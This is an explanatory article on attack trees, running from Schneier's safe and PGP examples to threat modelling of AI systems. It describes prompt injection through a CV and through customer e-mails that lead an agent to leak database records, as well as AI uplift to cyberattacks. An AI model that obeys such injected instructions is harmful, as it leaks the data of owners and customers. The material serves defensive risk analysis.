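# Schneier's attack trees and the analysis of AI misuse

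## What is an attack tree, and what is it for?

An attack tree is a diagram of the ways someone could attack a system. The root, at the top, is the attacker's overall goal. The tree branches down from there into the sub-goals that would achieve it, and then into the steps that would achieve each sub-goal. The leaves are single actions, such as bribing a guard or guessing a password, that the analyst does not break down further. The analyst gives each leaf a value, such as the cost of the action, and works up the tree to calculate the value for the whole attack. Security engineers use the result to decide which weaknesses to spend money on first. The method became well known mainly through the American cryptographer Bruce Schneier, who described it in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* in December 1999.

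### Origins

Schneier was not the first to draw such trees. They developed from the fault tree, an engineering diagram that starts from an unwanted event, such as a braking system failing to respond, and traces it back to the combinations of component failures that could cause it. *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013), a survey by Barbara Kordy and colleagues, dates fault tree analysis to 1961. In *Management Issues*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, Ross Anderson drew a fault tree for cash-machine fraud and noted that such "threat trees" were standard practice in the US Department of Defense. Machine parts fail at random, but an attacker chooses the part and the moment that will do the most damage.

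Jonathan Weiss proposed the same structure for security in 1991, but hardly anyone noticed until Schneier wrote about it, according to *Graph models for Cybersecurity* (2023). Edward Amoroso described threat trees in a 1994 book. He had first come across the idea on a project with people from the defence and intelligence communities, according to Amenaza Technologies' *Attack Tree Origins*. Schneier filed for a patent in December 1996 and received it two years later, as *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures* (1998). In September 1998, he published *Toward a Secure System Engineering Methodology* (1998) with Chris Salter, Sami Saydjari and Jim Wallner. The paper came out of a working group that the US National Security Agency sponsored. Salter and Wallner worked for the agency, and Saydjari worked for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

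The magazine article followed in 1999, and a chapter in Schneier's book *Secrets & Lies* in 2000. By then he had been giving talks on the subject for some years. Amenaza Technologies, which sells attack-tree software and so has an interest in the story, dates the invention to the late 1980s or early 1990s and doubts that the method would have got out of classified work without Schneier. It seems fair to credit several people with arriving at the idea, some of them in secret, and Schneier with making it popular.

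### Opening a safe

Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, explained the method with a physical safe. The root is "open the safe", which a thief can do in four ways: pick the lock, cut the safe open, arrange for a faulty installation, or learn the combination. The thief can learn the combination by finding it written down or by getting it from someone who knows it, through bribery, blackmail, threats or eavesdropping.

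Nearly all of these are alternatives, so "Open the safe" is an OR node, which succeeds if any one of its children does. The exception is eavesdropping, which is an AND node and succeeds only if all of its children do, because the thief has to listen in on a conversation *and* get the owner to say the combination during it.

The patent has the same tree with a full set of values for the leaves. Schneier stressed that the numbers were only examples.

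| Leaf | Cost | Special equipment? | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the safe open | $10,000 | yes | 80% |
| Pick the lock | $30,000 | yes | 70% |
| Arrange a faulty installation | $100,000 | no | 15% |
| Find the combination written down | $75,000 | no | 30% |
| Bribe someone who knows it | $60,000 | no | 25% |
| Blackmail someone who knows it | $100,000 | no | 15% |
| Threaten someone who knows it | $20,000 | no | 15% |
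| Eavesdrop, part one: listen in | $20,000 | yes | 60% |
| Eavesdrop, part two: get the combination said aloud | $40,000 | no | 20% |

The simplest value to record at a leaf is whether the action is possible. An OR node is possible if at least one child is, and an AND node only if every child is. If the thief can plant a microphone but can't get the owner to say the combination, eavesdropping is impossible because it requires both. In the magazine version of the example, only cutting the safe open and bribing the owner are possible, so the defender knows to spend money on preventing those two attacks. Other yes-or-no values, such as legal or illegal, are combined up the tree in much the same way.

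An attack tree is more informative when its nodes carry costs instead of yes-or-no values. At an OR node, a thief needs only one of the alternatives, so the node takes the cost of its cheapest child. At an AND node, the thief has to pay for every step, so the node takes the sum. In the patent's tree, eavesdropping costs $20,000 + $40,000 = $60,000. Getting the combination out of a person costs the least of $60,000 (a bribe), $100,000 (blackmail), $20,000 (threats) and $60,000 (eavesdropping), which is $20,000. Finding it written down would cost $75,000, so the cheapest way to learn the combination also costs $20,000. The root takes the least of $20,000 for learning the combination, $30,000 for picking the lock, $100,000 for the faulty installation and $10,000 for cutting, so the cheapest way to open the safe is to cut it, for $10,000.

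An analyst can also combine two kinds of value, for example to find the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment. The analyst removes every leaf with a "yes" in the third column and recalculates. In the magazine article, the cheapest such attack is a bribe of $20,000. (The patent swaps the prices of bribes and threats.) Schneier then supposed that the employer raised the pay of the person who knows the combination, so that a bribe had to reach $80,000. The cheapest attack then rises to $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to make the threats.

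The defender has raised the cost of bribery by $60,000 but the cost of opening the safe by only $40,000, because the thief switches to another branch of the tree. Showing this difference is most of the reason for drawing a tree. Any pay rise beyond the point where a bribe costs $60,000 is wasted. Nor does a pay rise deter a thief who owns cutting equipment, since he doesn't need to bribe anyone.

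### Probabilities

An analyst may want numbers other than cost. Schneier mentioned in the article that a leaf can carry a probability of success, but he gave no rule for combining probabilities, and the rules for combining costs do not work for them.

For an AND node whose steps are independent of each other, the probabilities multiply. With the patent's figures, eavesdropping works with probability 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, well below the chance of either step alone. At an OR node the answer depends on how the attacker behaves. An attacker who can try both branches fails only if both fail, so the chance of success is

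1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

An attacker who gets only one try will choose the better branch, so the node's value is the larger of p₁ and p₂. According to *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling*, Ronald Yager described both this attacker and one who can try every branch in 2005, and thought the second unrealistic in most situations. That seems right for a safe, since a burglar whose drill has just failed is unlikely to have time to try the lock, blackmail and bribery as well.

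The choice affects both the probability and the cost. The formula gives a 98% chance of opening the safe for a burglar who tries everything in the table. For one who picks a single method, the chance is 80%, which is the chance of cutting through. The rule that an OR node costs as much as its cheapest child assumes that the burglar pays for only one branch, so an analyst who reports "$10,000" next to "98%" has combined the cost of one method with the probability of success from trying them all.

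The patent's rule for an OR node with independent branches is to add their probabilities, which is wrong because it counts twice the cases in which both branches would have worked. With the patent's own figures, the safe would open with a probability of 262%. The general formula a few lines later, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B), is correct, and for independent branches it is equivalent to the expression above.

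Treating the leaves as independent is a large assumption. In the safe tree, the leaves that involve a person all involve much the same person, and an owner too loyal to take a bribe is probably also hard to trick into saying the combination. When chances rise and fall together like this, the multiplication rule gives too low an estimate for AND nodes, and the try-everything rule gives too high an estimate for OR nodes.

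In the patent, Schneier distinguished two probabilities at a leaf, the chance that an attack succeeds and the chance that a given attacker will attempt it. Success rates at an OR node need not add up to 100%, but the chances of attempting each branch must if the attacker attempts exactly one: 25% for learning the combination, 30% each for the lock and the cutting gear, and 15% for the installer. Some doubt that analysts can find such figures. Phillip Brooke and Richard Paige, who adapted fault trees to security in 2003, thought it "difficult to assign useful probabilities to the events" in computer security, and preferred to use the tree only to see *how* a system could fail.

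### Which attacker?

Each of these numbers depends on the thief as well as the safe. Salter and colleagues therefore described possible adversaries by their resources, access and tolerance of risk, and compared these descriptions with each vulnerability to see whether that vulnerability posed an actual threat. A defender needs countermeasures only for attacks that some real adversary could and would want to mount.

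In Schneier's examples, a defender worried about organised crime has to consider expensive attacks and attackers who are willing to go to jail, while terrorists may be willing to die. Bored graduate students who study a system for its own sake usually won't bribe or blackmail anyone, so the defender can ignore the branches that depend on those methods. An attacker's money limits how expensive an attack can be, skill and access determine which leaves are possible, and tolerance of risk determines which of those the attacker will try.

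The cost of an action can also depend on the attacker. A thief who is a locksmith can spend an evening opening a lock that another thief would have to pay a locksmith to open. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, a passage on attack trees from a handbook on building secure servers, makes the same point about computing. It notes that cost estimates often assume the attacker hires others, and that for a skilled system cracker it may be more useful to estimate time. The solution is to recalculate the tree for each type of attacker worth considering.

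Later researchers tried to include the attacker's reasoning in the calculation. From 2006, a group in Estonia around Ahto Buldas and Jan Willemson calculated the attacker's expected outcome from the gain from success, the cost, the probability of success, the probability of getting caught and the likely penalty. They assumed a rational attacker, who takes the most profitable route and doesn't attack if no route is profitable. They used the model to assess two real internet voting systems, one Estonian and one American. The model is more complicated than Schneier's safe example because each leaf needs more than one number, and it doesn't cover terrorists and graduate students who attack for reasons other than money.

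### Reading someone's encrypted mail

The safe is a toy example. Schneier's larger example was PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a popular program for encrypting e-mail, and the goal at the root was to read a message encrypted with it. PGP used two ciphers. IDEA encrypted the message, and RSA protected the message's key so that only the recipient could recover it. Users argued about whether the RSA key should be 1024 or 2048 bits long.

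On the PGP tree, breaking either cipher is one branch among many. The recipient's private key sits in a file on a hard drive, protected by a passphrase. An attacker can copy the file from the drive or a backup tape, then get the passphrase by recording keystrokes, tricking the user or guessing. This is an AND node because the attacker needs both the file and the passphrase, but an ordinary burglar or hacker could get both. An attacker can also read the screen with a hidden camera, a Trojan horse or a receiver that picks up the monitor's radio emissions. Schneier concluded that the choice of algorithm and the length of the key were probably the least important influences on PGP's overall security. He compared using a longer key to planting an enormous stake in the ground and hoping the enemy runs straight into it, when a lower fence all the way round would do more good.

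The PGP tree in the patent has no prices on it, so this ranking comes from Schneier's experience as a cryptographer and not from a calculation. The ranking is still convincing because the tree lays out the alternatives together. Even without prices, it is clear that a thief would rather use a keystroke recorder than try to break a 2048-bit key.

### Building, checking and reusing a tree

In Schneier's method, the analyst first lists the attacker's possible goals and makes a separate tree for each. Forging a PGP signature is a different goal from reading a PGP message, for example, though the two trees may share branches. The analyst writes down every attack on the goal that comes to mind, then every way of carrying out each attack, and continues downwards. Someone else then adds what the analyst missed. This process may take months, and an attack may still be forgotten. The patent suggests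 adding a leaf for "unknown attack" under the OR nodes.

Assigning values to the leaves takes research. An analyst might mark it impossible for a thief to find the combination written down, because the procedure manual forbids staff to write it down. The analyst might then learn from interviews that several of them keep a written copy in a desk drawer.

Involving more people seems to help with finding attacks. In 1999 Anderson set his students an exam question about the security of a public lottery, partly to see whether many people working separately could assemble a good specification. One student pointed out that terminals that took the time from a radio signal would be open to jamming, which turned out to be a real weakness in an existing lottery. Working as a group seems to help less with arranging the attacks into a tree. A team that built a large set of trees on American elections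 for the Election Assistance Commission tried to sort its list of threats in a group session and failed, so individuals had to do the sorting instead. Shostack (2014) tells the election team's story in *Attack Trees*, a chapter of a standard handbook on threat modelling, the practice of working out in advance what could go wrong with a system.

A finished attack tree can be reused, which Schneier thought was one of its best features. For example, the PGP tree can be one branch of a larger tree whose goal is to read a message sent from one Windows computer to another. Whoever draws the larger tree needs only the value at the root of the PGP tree and does not have to understand ciphers. Several specialists can therefore work on one tree without seeing each other's parts, which would suit an intelligence agency. But a root value applies to only one question about one attacker. Someone who copies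 only "$10,000" from the safe tree into a tree for the whole building leaves out the fact that the $10,000 attack requires cutting equipment, and can no longer work out what a thief without any would do.

A tree is also useful without arithmetic. Its leaves show which assumptions the system's security rests on, for instance that nobody can bribe PGP's programmers. When a new attack or defence appears, the analyst changes the relevant leaf and sees how this affects the root. Some analysts also add defences to the diagram as separate nodes.

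### From a complete method to one tool among several

In 1998 tree-based analysis could be considered a full approach to threat modelling. By 2014 Shostack presented it as one building block, and as an alternative to STRIDE, a Microsoft checklist named for six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying having done something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege (gaining rights one should not have). An engineer using STRIDE checks whether any of the six could happen in each part of a system. The textbook chapter *Security Concepts and Principles* likewise covers trees under one heading with diagrams, lists and STRIDE.

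The demotion has a practical cause. Shostack found the 1998 paper helpful to experts but short on advice about how to generate a tree, what to put at the root, or how a non-specialist could judge the result. A checklist gives a beginner a starting point that a blank page headed "open the safe" does not. Shostack wrote that "It is very hard to create attack trees," while O'Reilly's handbook lists the speed and ease of drawing them among their great strengths. Both can be right, because a rough tree for one's own server takes an afternoon, but Shostack was also thinking of trees that strangers could rely on.

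He had three more specific complaints. The author of a tree can't tell from the tree that a branch is missing. A team that never thinks of pouring liquid nitrogen on the safe and hitting it with a hammer will probably end up with a safe that can't withstand it. Trees also tend to expand to include things their owner does not control. For example, the makers of a word processor can do nothing about a thief who chills a computer's memory chips and pulls them out. Finally, attack trees have no standard notation. If an outline lists "gather knowledge" and "gain insider access" under "attack voting equipment", a reader may be unable to tell whether the attacker needs both or just one.

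Attack trees work better in combination with other tools. Shostack recommended using STRIDE to check a tree that seems finished. Anderson described a NASA technique that works in the opposite direction from a tree, starting with the failure of each component and tracing its effect up to the mission. He thought a really thorough analysis might combine the two.

To avoid confusion between AND and OR, Shostack advised people drawing new trees to use OR trees. This also removes most of the arithmetic, because the cheapest attack in a tree with only OR nodes is the cheapest leaf. The tree then becomes a well-organised list of things to worry about.

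## How are attack trees used when someone turns an AI system against its owner?

The thief in Schneier's examples has to break into a safe or a mail program, but someone who attacks an AI system may be able to get the system to do the damage for him. Security researchers have drawn attack trees for this kind of attack with fairly small changes to Schneier's method.

### Prompt injection

The usual attack is prompt injection. The attacker hides instructions in material that the system reads, and the system follows them as if they came from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve them for interview, and the model may do so.

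In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote about prompt injection for other security professionals because he had noticed that many of them misunderstood it. Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a form on a website. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the visitor's text to the database as data, which the database never runs as a command. A language model has no such separation between commands and data. When a recruiter uses one to review a candidate's CV, the model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next.

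For this reason David C thought developers might never be able to prevent prompt injection completely, and that they should limit what a system can do after an injection succeeds. He liked the rule that a model reading someone's material should have no more privileges than that person. For example, a model that reads e-mail from strangers should have only the tools its owner would give a stranger.

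Developers also train models to resist injections, though Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reported a case in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. An agent is a language model that can use tools, for instance to run commands or send messages, so hijacking one can do much more harm than getting a CV wrongly approved. According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), attacks have also become more practical. Early ones needed access to a model's inner workings, but later ones work without it.

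### MATRA and the malicious customer

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for an agent's owner to work out how much harm an injection could do. The analyst first lists what the owner could lose, such as a database or a set of passwords. The owner rates how bad it would be if each were leaked, corrupted or unavailable. The analyst then draws an attack tree for each serious outcome.

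The tree has four levels. The root is the impact, such as "customer data leaks". The second level contains the objectives, and the root is an AND node because the attacker must achieve all of them. Each objective is an OR node, and the analyst picks the alternative techniques under it from public catalogues of attacks on AI systems. Each leaf is a vector, which is a technique applied at a particular place in this system, such as an injection through a support e-mail.

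The analyst rates the likelihood of each vector as low, moderate or high, based on whether the attacker has the skill it requires and how likely it is to succeed against the existing defences. An objective takes the highest likelihood among its vectors, since the attacker will choose the easiest. The root takes the lowest likelihood among its objectives, since the attack fails if any objective fails. Finally, the analyst scores likelihood and impact as 1 for low, 2 for moderate and 3 for high, and multiplies the two to get a risk between 1 and 9.

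Van hamme and colleagues tried this on OpenClaw, a free personal agent that became very popular in early 2026. They imagined a developer who runs an online booking service alone and instructs OpenClaw through the messaging app Telegram. The agent can run commands on the developer's computer, query the live customer database, and read and answer support e-mails. The attacker is a customer with little technical skill who wants other customers' personal data. His objectives are to manipulate the agent with an injected instruction and to get the data out.

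| Defences | Manipulate the agent | Get the data out | Lower of the two | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default settings | high | high | high | high | 9 (very high) |
| Sandbox | high | high | high | high | 9 (very high) |
| Sandbox, plus limits on outgoing e-mail and links | high | low | low | high | 3 (moderate) |

The agent runs its commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no network connection, so those commands cannot send data anywhere. But the agent's messaging tool runs outside the sandbox and can still send e-mail, and data can also leak through web links in the agent's Telegram replies. The objective's score is the highest score among these channels, so closing one has no effect on it while another is fully open. The risk falls only when the developer keeps the sandbox, limits outgoing e-mail to approved recipients and strips data from links.

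None of this affects the first objective. The agent has to read customers' e-mails to do its job, so the likelihood of manipulation stays high. A filter that cut the likelihood to moderate would lower the risk to 6, but nobody can promise a filter that would cut it to low. The arithmetic supports David C's general argument for limiting what the agent can do.

However, the final score of 3 may understate the risk. The agent is supposed to answer customers' e-mails, and the attacker is a customer. The agent could presumably send him the data in an ordinary reply if the list of approved recipients includes customers, but excluding them would prevent it from doing much of its job. The label "moderate" also needs care, because a high impact allows only scores of 3, 6 and 9, so 3 is the lowest that any defence could achieve.

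The score also undervalues the sandbox, which closes a real channel. Van hamme and colleagues therefore recommend looking at all the open vectors, not only the easiest one.

### Highest and lowest compared with probabilities

MATRA's rules give different answers from the rules for probabilities. Suppose an attack has two objectives, each with a 0.5 chance of success. MATRA takes the lower value, 0.5, but if the objectives are independent, the chance of achieving both is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If a single objective has two alternative vectors, each with a 0.5 chance of success, MATRA takes the higher value, again 0.5, but an attacker who can try both will succeed with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

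In a whole tree, the first error raises the estimate and the second lowers it. With two objectives and two such vectors under each, MATRA's rule gives 0.5 and the probability rules give 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. With four vectors under each objective, the probability rules give 0.88 and MATRA's rule still gives 0.5. The second error is more worrying because agents tend to have many ways in and many ways out. A customer whose first e-mail fails can also send another, which is easier than continuing a burglary with a broken drill. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may underestimate the risk when several moderate paths interact.

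Picking the higher or lower of two labels still has advantages. Labels such as "moderate" can't be multiplied, but this method requires only that they have an order. Taking the lowest value at an AND node is also cautious, because the chance that several things all happen can't exceed the chance of the least likely one.

The MATRA paper lists other weaknesses. The likelihoods come from expert judgement, and nobody attacked the imaginary booking service to check them. The paper suggests using results from real tests to improve them. As with any attack tree, the analyst can include only the attacks that he knows about or finds in the catalogues. The paper applies the method only to a single agent, not to several agents that pass messages to each other, and does not include the separate kind of analysis used for privacy threats.

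### Attack–defence trees

In MATRA a defence changes the value of a leaf but does not appear in the tree, whereas an attack–defence tree includes defences as nodes. In Schweitzer's doctoral thesis, *Attack–Defense Trees* (2013), each node can have one child of the opposite kind, which counters it and can be countered in turn. For example, attackers may guess passwords by trying every word in the dictionary. If a company responds by requiring complicated passwords, its staff may write them on sticky notes. The tree records why the company adopted a defence and whether attackers have since found a way round it.

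A counter that works with probability *d* multiplies the attack's probability by 1 − *d*. In one of Schweitzer's examples, an attacker wants to infect a computer. He sends a virus by e-mail (probability 0.48) or on a USB stick (0.35), so at least one arrives with probability 0.66. Antivirus software counters this with probability 0.23, the chance that the user has installed it and is running it and that the attacker hasn't planted a fake version. Someone must then open the file (0.39), so the attack succeeds with probability 0.66 × (1 − 0.23) × 0.39, or about 20%.

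That calculation treats all the events as independent. Schweitzer then allowed for some obvious connections, such as people being more likely to open an infected file if someone has sent them one. The probability rose to 27%, although each event was as likely overall as before. The figures are invented, but they show that an analyst can estimate every leaf correctly and still be wrong by a third at the root.

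### A healthcare assistant

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, used attack–defence trees to study a design for an AI assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians and can look up health records. They drew a tree for each of three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, and blocking access to them. Each path through a tree has two steps: the attacker gains some kind of access, perhaps by stealing a login, and then uses it, perhaps to inject a prompt.

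For the leaf values they turned to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard that security teams use to rate software flaws. Part of a CVSS score measures how easy a flaw is to exploit:

exploitability = 8.22 × attack vector × attack complexity × privileges required × user interaction.

Each factor is a number from a published table, and it is larger when the attack is easier. An attack that works over the internet, under ordinary conditions, without an account or a user's help, scores 3.89, the maximum. For each leaf, Nagaraja and Bahsi looked for a similar flaw in the public databases and reused its ratings. They combined the values as MATRA does, taking the highest at an OR node and the lowest when the attacker needs every step. At the root they added a number for the severity of the goal, which gives a score out of 10.

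Of the 15 main branches in the three trees, 13 scored 7.5, the highest score the study's method allowed. The study treats each goal as harming only one of confidentiality, integrity and availability, which adds 3.60 for severity. The rest of the score can add at most 3.89, and the total rounds up to 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute the clustering to their choice of severe goals and easily reached systems, with no defences yet in place. They argue that the scores are more useful for comparing defences than for ranking attacks. That seems right, since a ranking with 13 of 15 branches tied for the top score doesn't show which to address first.

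They then added defences to the prompt-injection path for the first goal and recalculated it.

| Defences added | Gaining access | Injecting the prompt | Lower of the two | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Secure users' devices | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| Secure all five routes to access | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 |
| Clean and separate the input only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 |
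| Secure all five routes and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 |

Securing one route has a limited effect because the attacker switches to another, as Schneier's thief does when bribery becomes expensive. Securing all five routes also makes the injection harder, because the model is built on the assumption that a foothold that is hard to gain is also hard to use.

Human approval of risky actions, in the last row, doesn't change the score. Nagaraja and Bahsi count this as an advantage of the method because it helps a hospital avoid paying twice for the same protection. They still recommend approval as a safeguard for actions with serious consequences. But the score stays the same only because the method takes the lower of two numbers. If the steps had probabilities and were independent, making the second step harder would always reduce the chance of completing both. A hospital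 that relied on the score alone would miss the value of a second defence that was no stronger than the first.

The five routes to access all involve the channel between the user and the assistant: stolen logins, infected devices, malicious users, stolen access keys and intercepted traffic. The tree requires one of these routes even for injections from outside sources, such as a tampered medical knowledge base. But an attacker who can alter the knowledge base would seem to need none of them, just as the malicious customer needs only an e-mail address. Stronger logins would probably do much less against such tampering than the drop from 7.5 to 5.3 suggests.

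### Harm without an attacker

One of MATRA's cases has no attacker. The developer asks OpenClaw to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the unpaid condition, so it cancels the paid ones as well. Customers receive cancellation notices, the payment system tries to refund them, and the revenue reports are wrong.

Van hamme and colleagues model an agent's mistake with the same kind of tree they use for an attack. The root is "booking records corrupted", which requires the agent to make a mistake and the mistake to change the data. They rate the first as moderately likely and the second as highly likely, so the overall likelihood is moderate and the risk is 6. Giving the agent read-only access to the database reduces the risk to 3, but it would also stop the agent from doing what the developer asked, since cancelling a booking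 means changing a record. They also suggest having a person confirm each change before it becomes permanent, which would avoid this problem.

The case study rates accidental corruption of the database as a moderate impact and deliberate corruption, by the attackers in the other trees, as a high one. MATRA uses the highest rating for both, which raises the accident's score to 6. With its own moderate rating, the accident would score 4 by default and 2 with the read-only database.

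Including accidents makes an attack tree more like the fault tree it came from. Schweitzer noted that the study of accidents and the study of attacks had become largely separate fields with their own tools. An analyst has reason to use both sets of tools for an agent that can act without confirmation, because the same database access makes both the attack and the accident possible. The root needs only a small change, from "corrupt the booking records", which describes someone's goal, to "booking records corrupted", which describes a loss.

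The leaves change more. An accident doesn't depend on an attacker's budget, skill or fear of prison, so MATRA replaces the attacker's capability with an estimate of how often the mistake occurs by itself. There is also no longer a reason to take the highest value at an OR node, because that rule assumes an attacker who looks for the easiest route. Any of the agent's possible mistakes can happen on any request, so their chances accumulate, as they did for the attacker who could try both vectors. The chances also accumulate over time. If one request in a thousand goes wrong, a developer who makes a thousand requests has a 63% chance of at least one accident.

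## How are attack trees used when the attacker has AI as a tool?

An attacker who uses AI against someone else's system still has to complete the same steps, but the AI changes the values on the leaves. For example, it may make a convincing phishing e-mail cheaper to write or a flaw in a server easier to find. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much an AI system raises an attacker's chances or lowers his costs compared with having no AI. The analyst wants to know how much the value at the root changes as a result.

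*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) separates uplift, where a person attacks with AI's help, from autonomy, where the AI carries out the whole attack. It tests uplift with hacking puzzles that each need a particular skill, and autonomy with complete attacks in simulated environments.

### Standard lists of attack stages

Analysts of uplift usually start from a ready-made list of stages, so they avoid Shostack's complaint about having to start from a blank page. The older list is the cyber kill chain from the defence company Lockheed Martin. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2011) is concerned with well-funded groups that spend years breaking into sensitive networks. The chain's seven stages are reconnaissance (studying the target), weaponisation (preparing the malicious software), delivery, exploitation (using a flaw to run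 the software), installation, command and control (communicating with the infected machine), and actions on objectives, such as stealing data. According to Lockheed Martin's *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain®*, adversaries must complete the chain to reach their objective. In an attack tree, the chain would therefore be one AND node with seven children.

The other list is ATT&CK, a catalogue of real attackers' behaviour from the American non-profit MITRE. It sorts behaviour into tactics, which are the attacker's immediate aims, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. For example, sending a malicious attachment is a technique for the tactic "initial access". The October 2026 version has 15 tactics and 227 techniques for attacks on organisations' networks, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), and includes new techniques that involve AI. MITRE added the fifteenth tactic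 in April by splitting "defense evasion" into stealth and defense impairment.

In ATT&CK, tactics resemble the children of an AND node, and techniques resemble the alternatives under an OR node. But a real attack may skip some tactics, repeat others or take them in a different order, so ATT&CK is not itself a tree.

### The arithmetic of uplift

Suppose an attack has five required steps, with chances of success of 0.9, 0.3, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.5, each assuming the earlier steps have worked. The chance of completing the attack is the product, about 1.1%. The table shows how this changes if AI improves some of the steps.

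| Improvement | Chance of the whole attack | Compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1% | 1 × |
| First step, from 0.9 to 1.0 | 1.2% | 1.1 × |
| Second step, from 0.3 to 0.9 | 3.2% | 3 × |
| Fourth step, from 0.1 to 0.5 | 5.4% | 5 × |
| Second and fourth steps together | 16.2% | 15 × |

Tripling the chance that any one step succeeds triples the chance that the whole attack does, however hard the other steps are. With the second step's chance raised to 0.9, someone could truthfully report either that AI had tripled the risk or that 97% of attacks would still fail. The other steps still limit the result, so even if AI made every step except the fourth certain to work, the attack would succeed only one time in ten.

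AI helps little with steps that are already easy. At best it makes a step certain, which multiplies the root probability by about 1.1 if the step's probability was 0.9 and by 10 if it was 0.1. Uplift at several steps also multiplies, as the last row shows. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that a capability may look tolerable alone but cause concern in combination with another.

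Costs work differently because they add up. If a step takes 5% of an attack's budget, making that step cheaper can save at most 5% of the total.

### Google DeepMind's cost estimates

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the main danger is that AI could sharply reduce the time or expertise needed for the hardest stages of an attack. For instance, finding an unknown software flaw can take an expert months, which keeps many attackers from trying.

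They proposed tracking these costs with a basket of typical attacks, much as statisticians track inflation with a basket of typical goods. They studied more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of past break-ins, and chose seven types of attack: phishing, malware, denial of service, intercepting communications, SQL injection, attacks on previously unknown flaws, and cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page.

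Rodriguez and colleagues next looked for bottlenecks, which they defined as stages that account for at least 10% of an attack's total cost. Ten of Google's offensive security experts estimated the cost of repeating thirteen well-known attacks without AI. Each expert took two attacks and estimated the working days and expenses for every stage, assuming an attacker of middling skill by Google's standards. The researchers then converted the working days into dollars using a salary of $500,000.

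| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponisation | 9 | 36% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 18% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 10% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6% |
| Installation | 2 | 3% |

On these averages, if an AI did all the weaponisation for free, the attacker would still pay almost two-thirds of the original cost. Free installation would barely lower the total. The averages come from few cases, though, and one attack, the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign, raises the share for actions on objectives from 11% to 18%. The experts were also estimating the costs of attacks that had succeeded, so a stage that is cheap to attempt but usually fails would not show up as a bottleneck.

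Rodriguez and colleagues then tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model that was current in early 2025, on 50 hacking challenges. It solved 11, including one of the 12 hard ones. They concluded that AI at that time mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale. That result is now out of date. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that by April 2026 the best model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten tries.

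In the old results, the model did best at staying hidden, solving 40% of those challenges, and worst at exploiting flaws, solving 6%. Staying hidden matters mostly during installation and command and control, which together make up about a tenth of an average attack's cost, so the model's best skill could lower that cost only slightly. It might have raised the chance of success much more, since defenders can't stop an attack they don't notice.

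An AI's success on a challenge also does not show how much money it would save an attacker. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest measuring how much time AI saves and how reliably it works, but they report success rates and a heat map of possible savings, and do not estimate a new cost for an attack. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue that capability scores should be inputs to a risk model, not its output.

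The comparison with inflation also has a weakness, because a price index averages over a basket, while an attacker can choose the cheapest item in it. If AI halved the cost of one type of attack and left the other six unchanged, the average would fall only a little, but attackers who could switch to that type might save a great deal. Schneier's rule for an OR node would reflect the change because it uses the cost of the cheapest child.

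### SaferAI's objection to attack trees

In their methodology paper, Murray and colleagues prefer to estimate how likely each step is to succeed. They think analysts can find bottlenecks just as well with likelihoods as with costs, and that likelihoods may suit more kinds of risk. They work at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management and applied the method to cyberattacks in December 2025.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) considered using Schneier's attack trees, with a tree for one typical network representing every network of that kind. They decided against it for three reasons, concluding that attack trees "capture the wrong level of abstraction" for this work. First, AI may help an attacker a lot on one network and very little on another, which a tree for one network can't capture. Second, data about particular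 network set-ups is scarce. Third, a full tree might need more expert estimates than anyone could collect, and might have so many connected values that the model could end up fitting quirks in its data.

The first two reasons are arguments against a detailed tree of one network, but not against trees in general. A leaf can be as broad as the analyst likes, and Schneier's PGP tree covered all PGP users, not one person's computer. The third reason is stronger because it applies to any large tree. Even the simplified model for one of SaferAI's scenarios needed 50 estimates from each expert.

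Instead of a full tree, Murray and colleagues use only the ATT&CK tactics that an attack requires, so the attacker must succeed at all of them. They split some tactics into techniques, for instance when AI helps with one technique more than another. They combine these techniques with AND nodes, with OR nodes if the attacker can try every technique, or with what they call CHOICE nodes if he can try only one.

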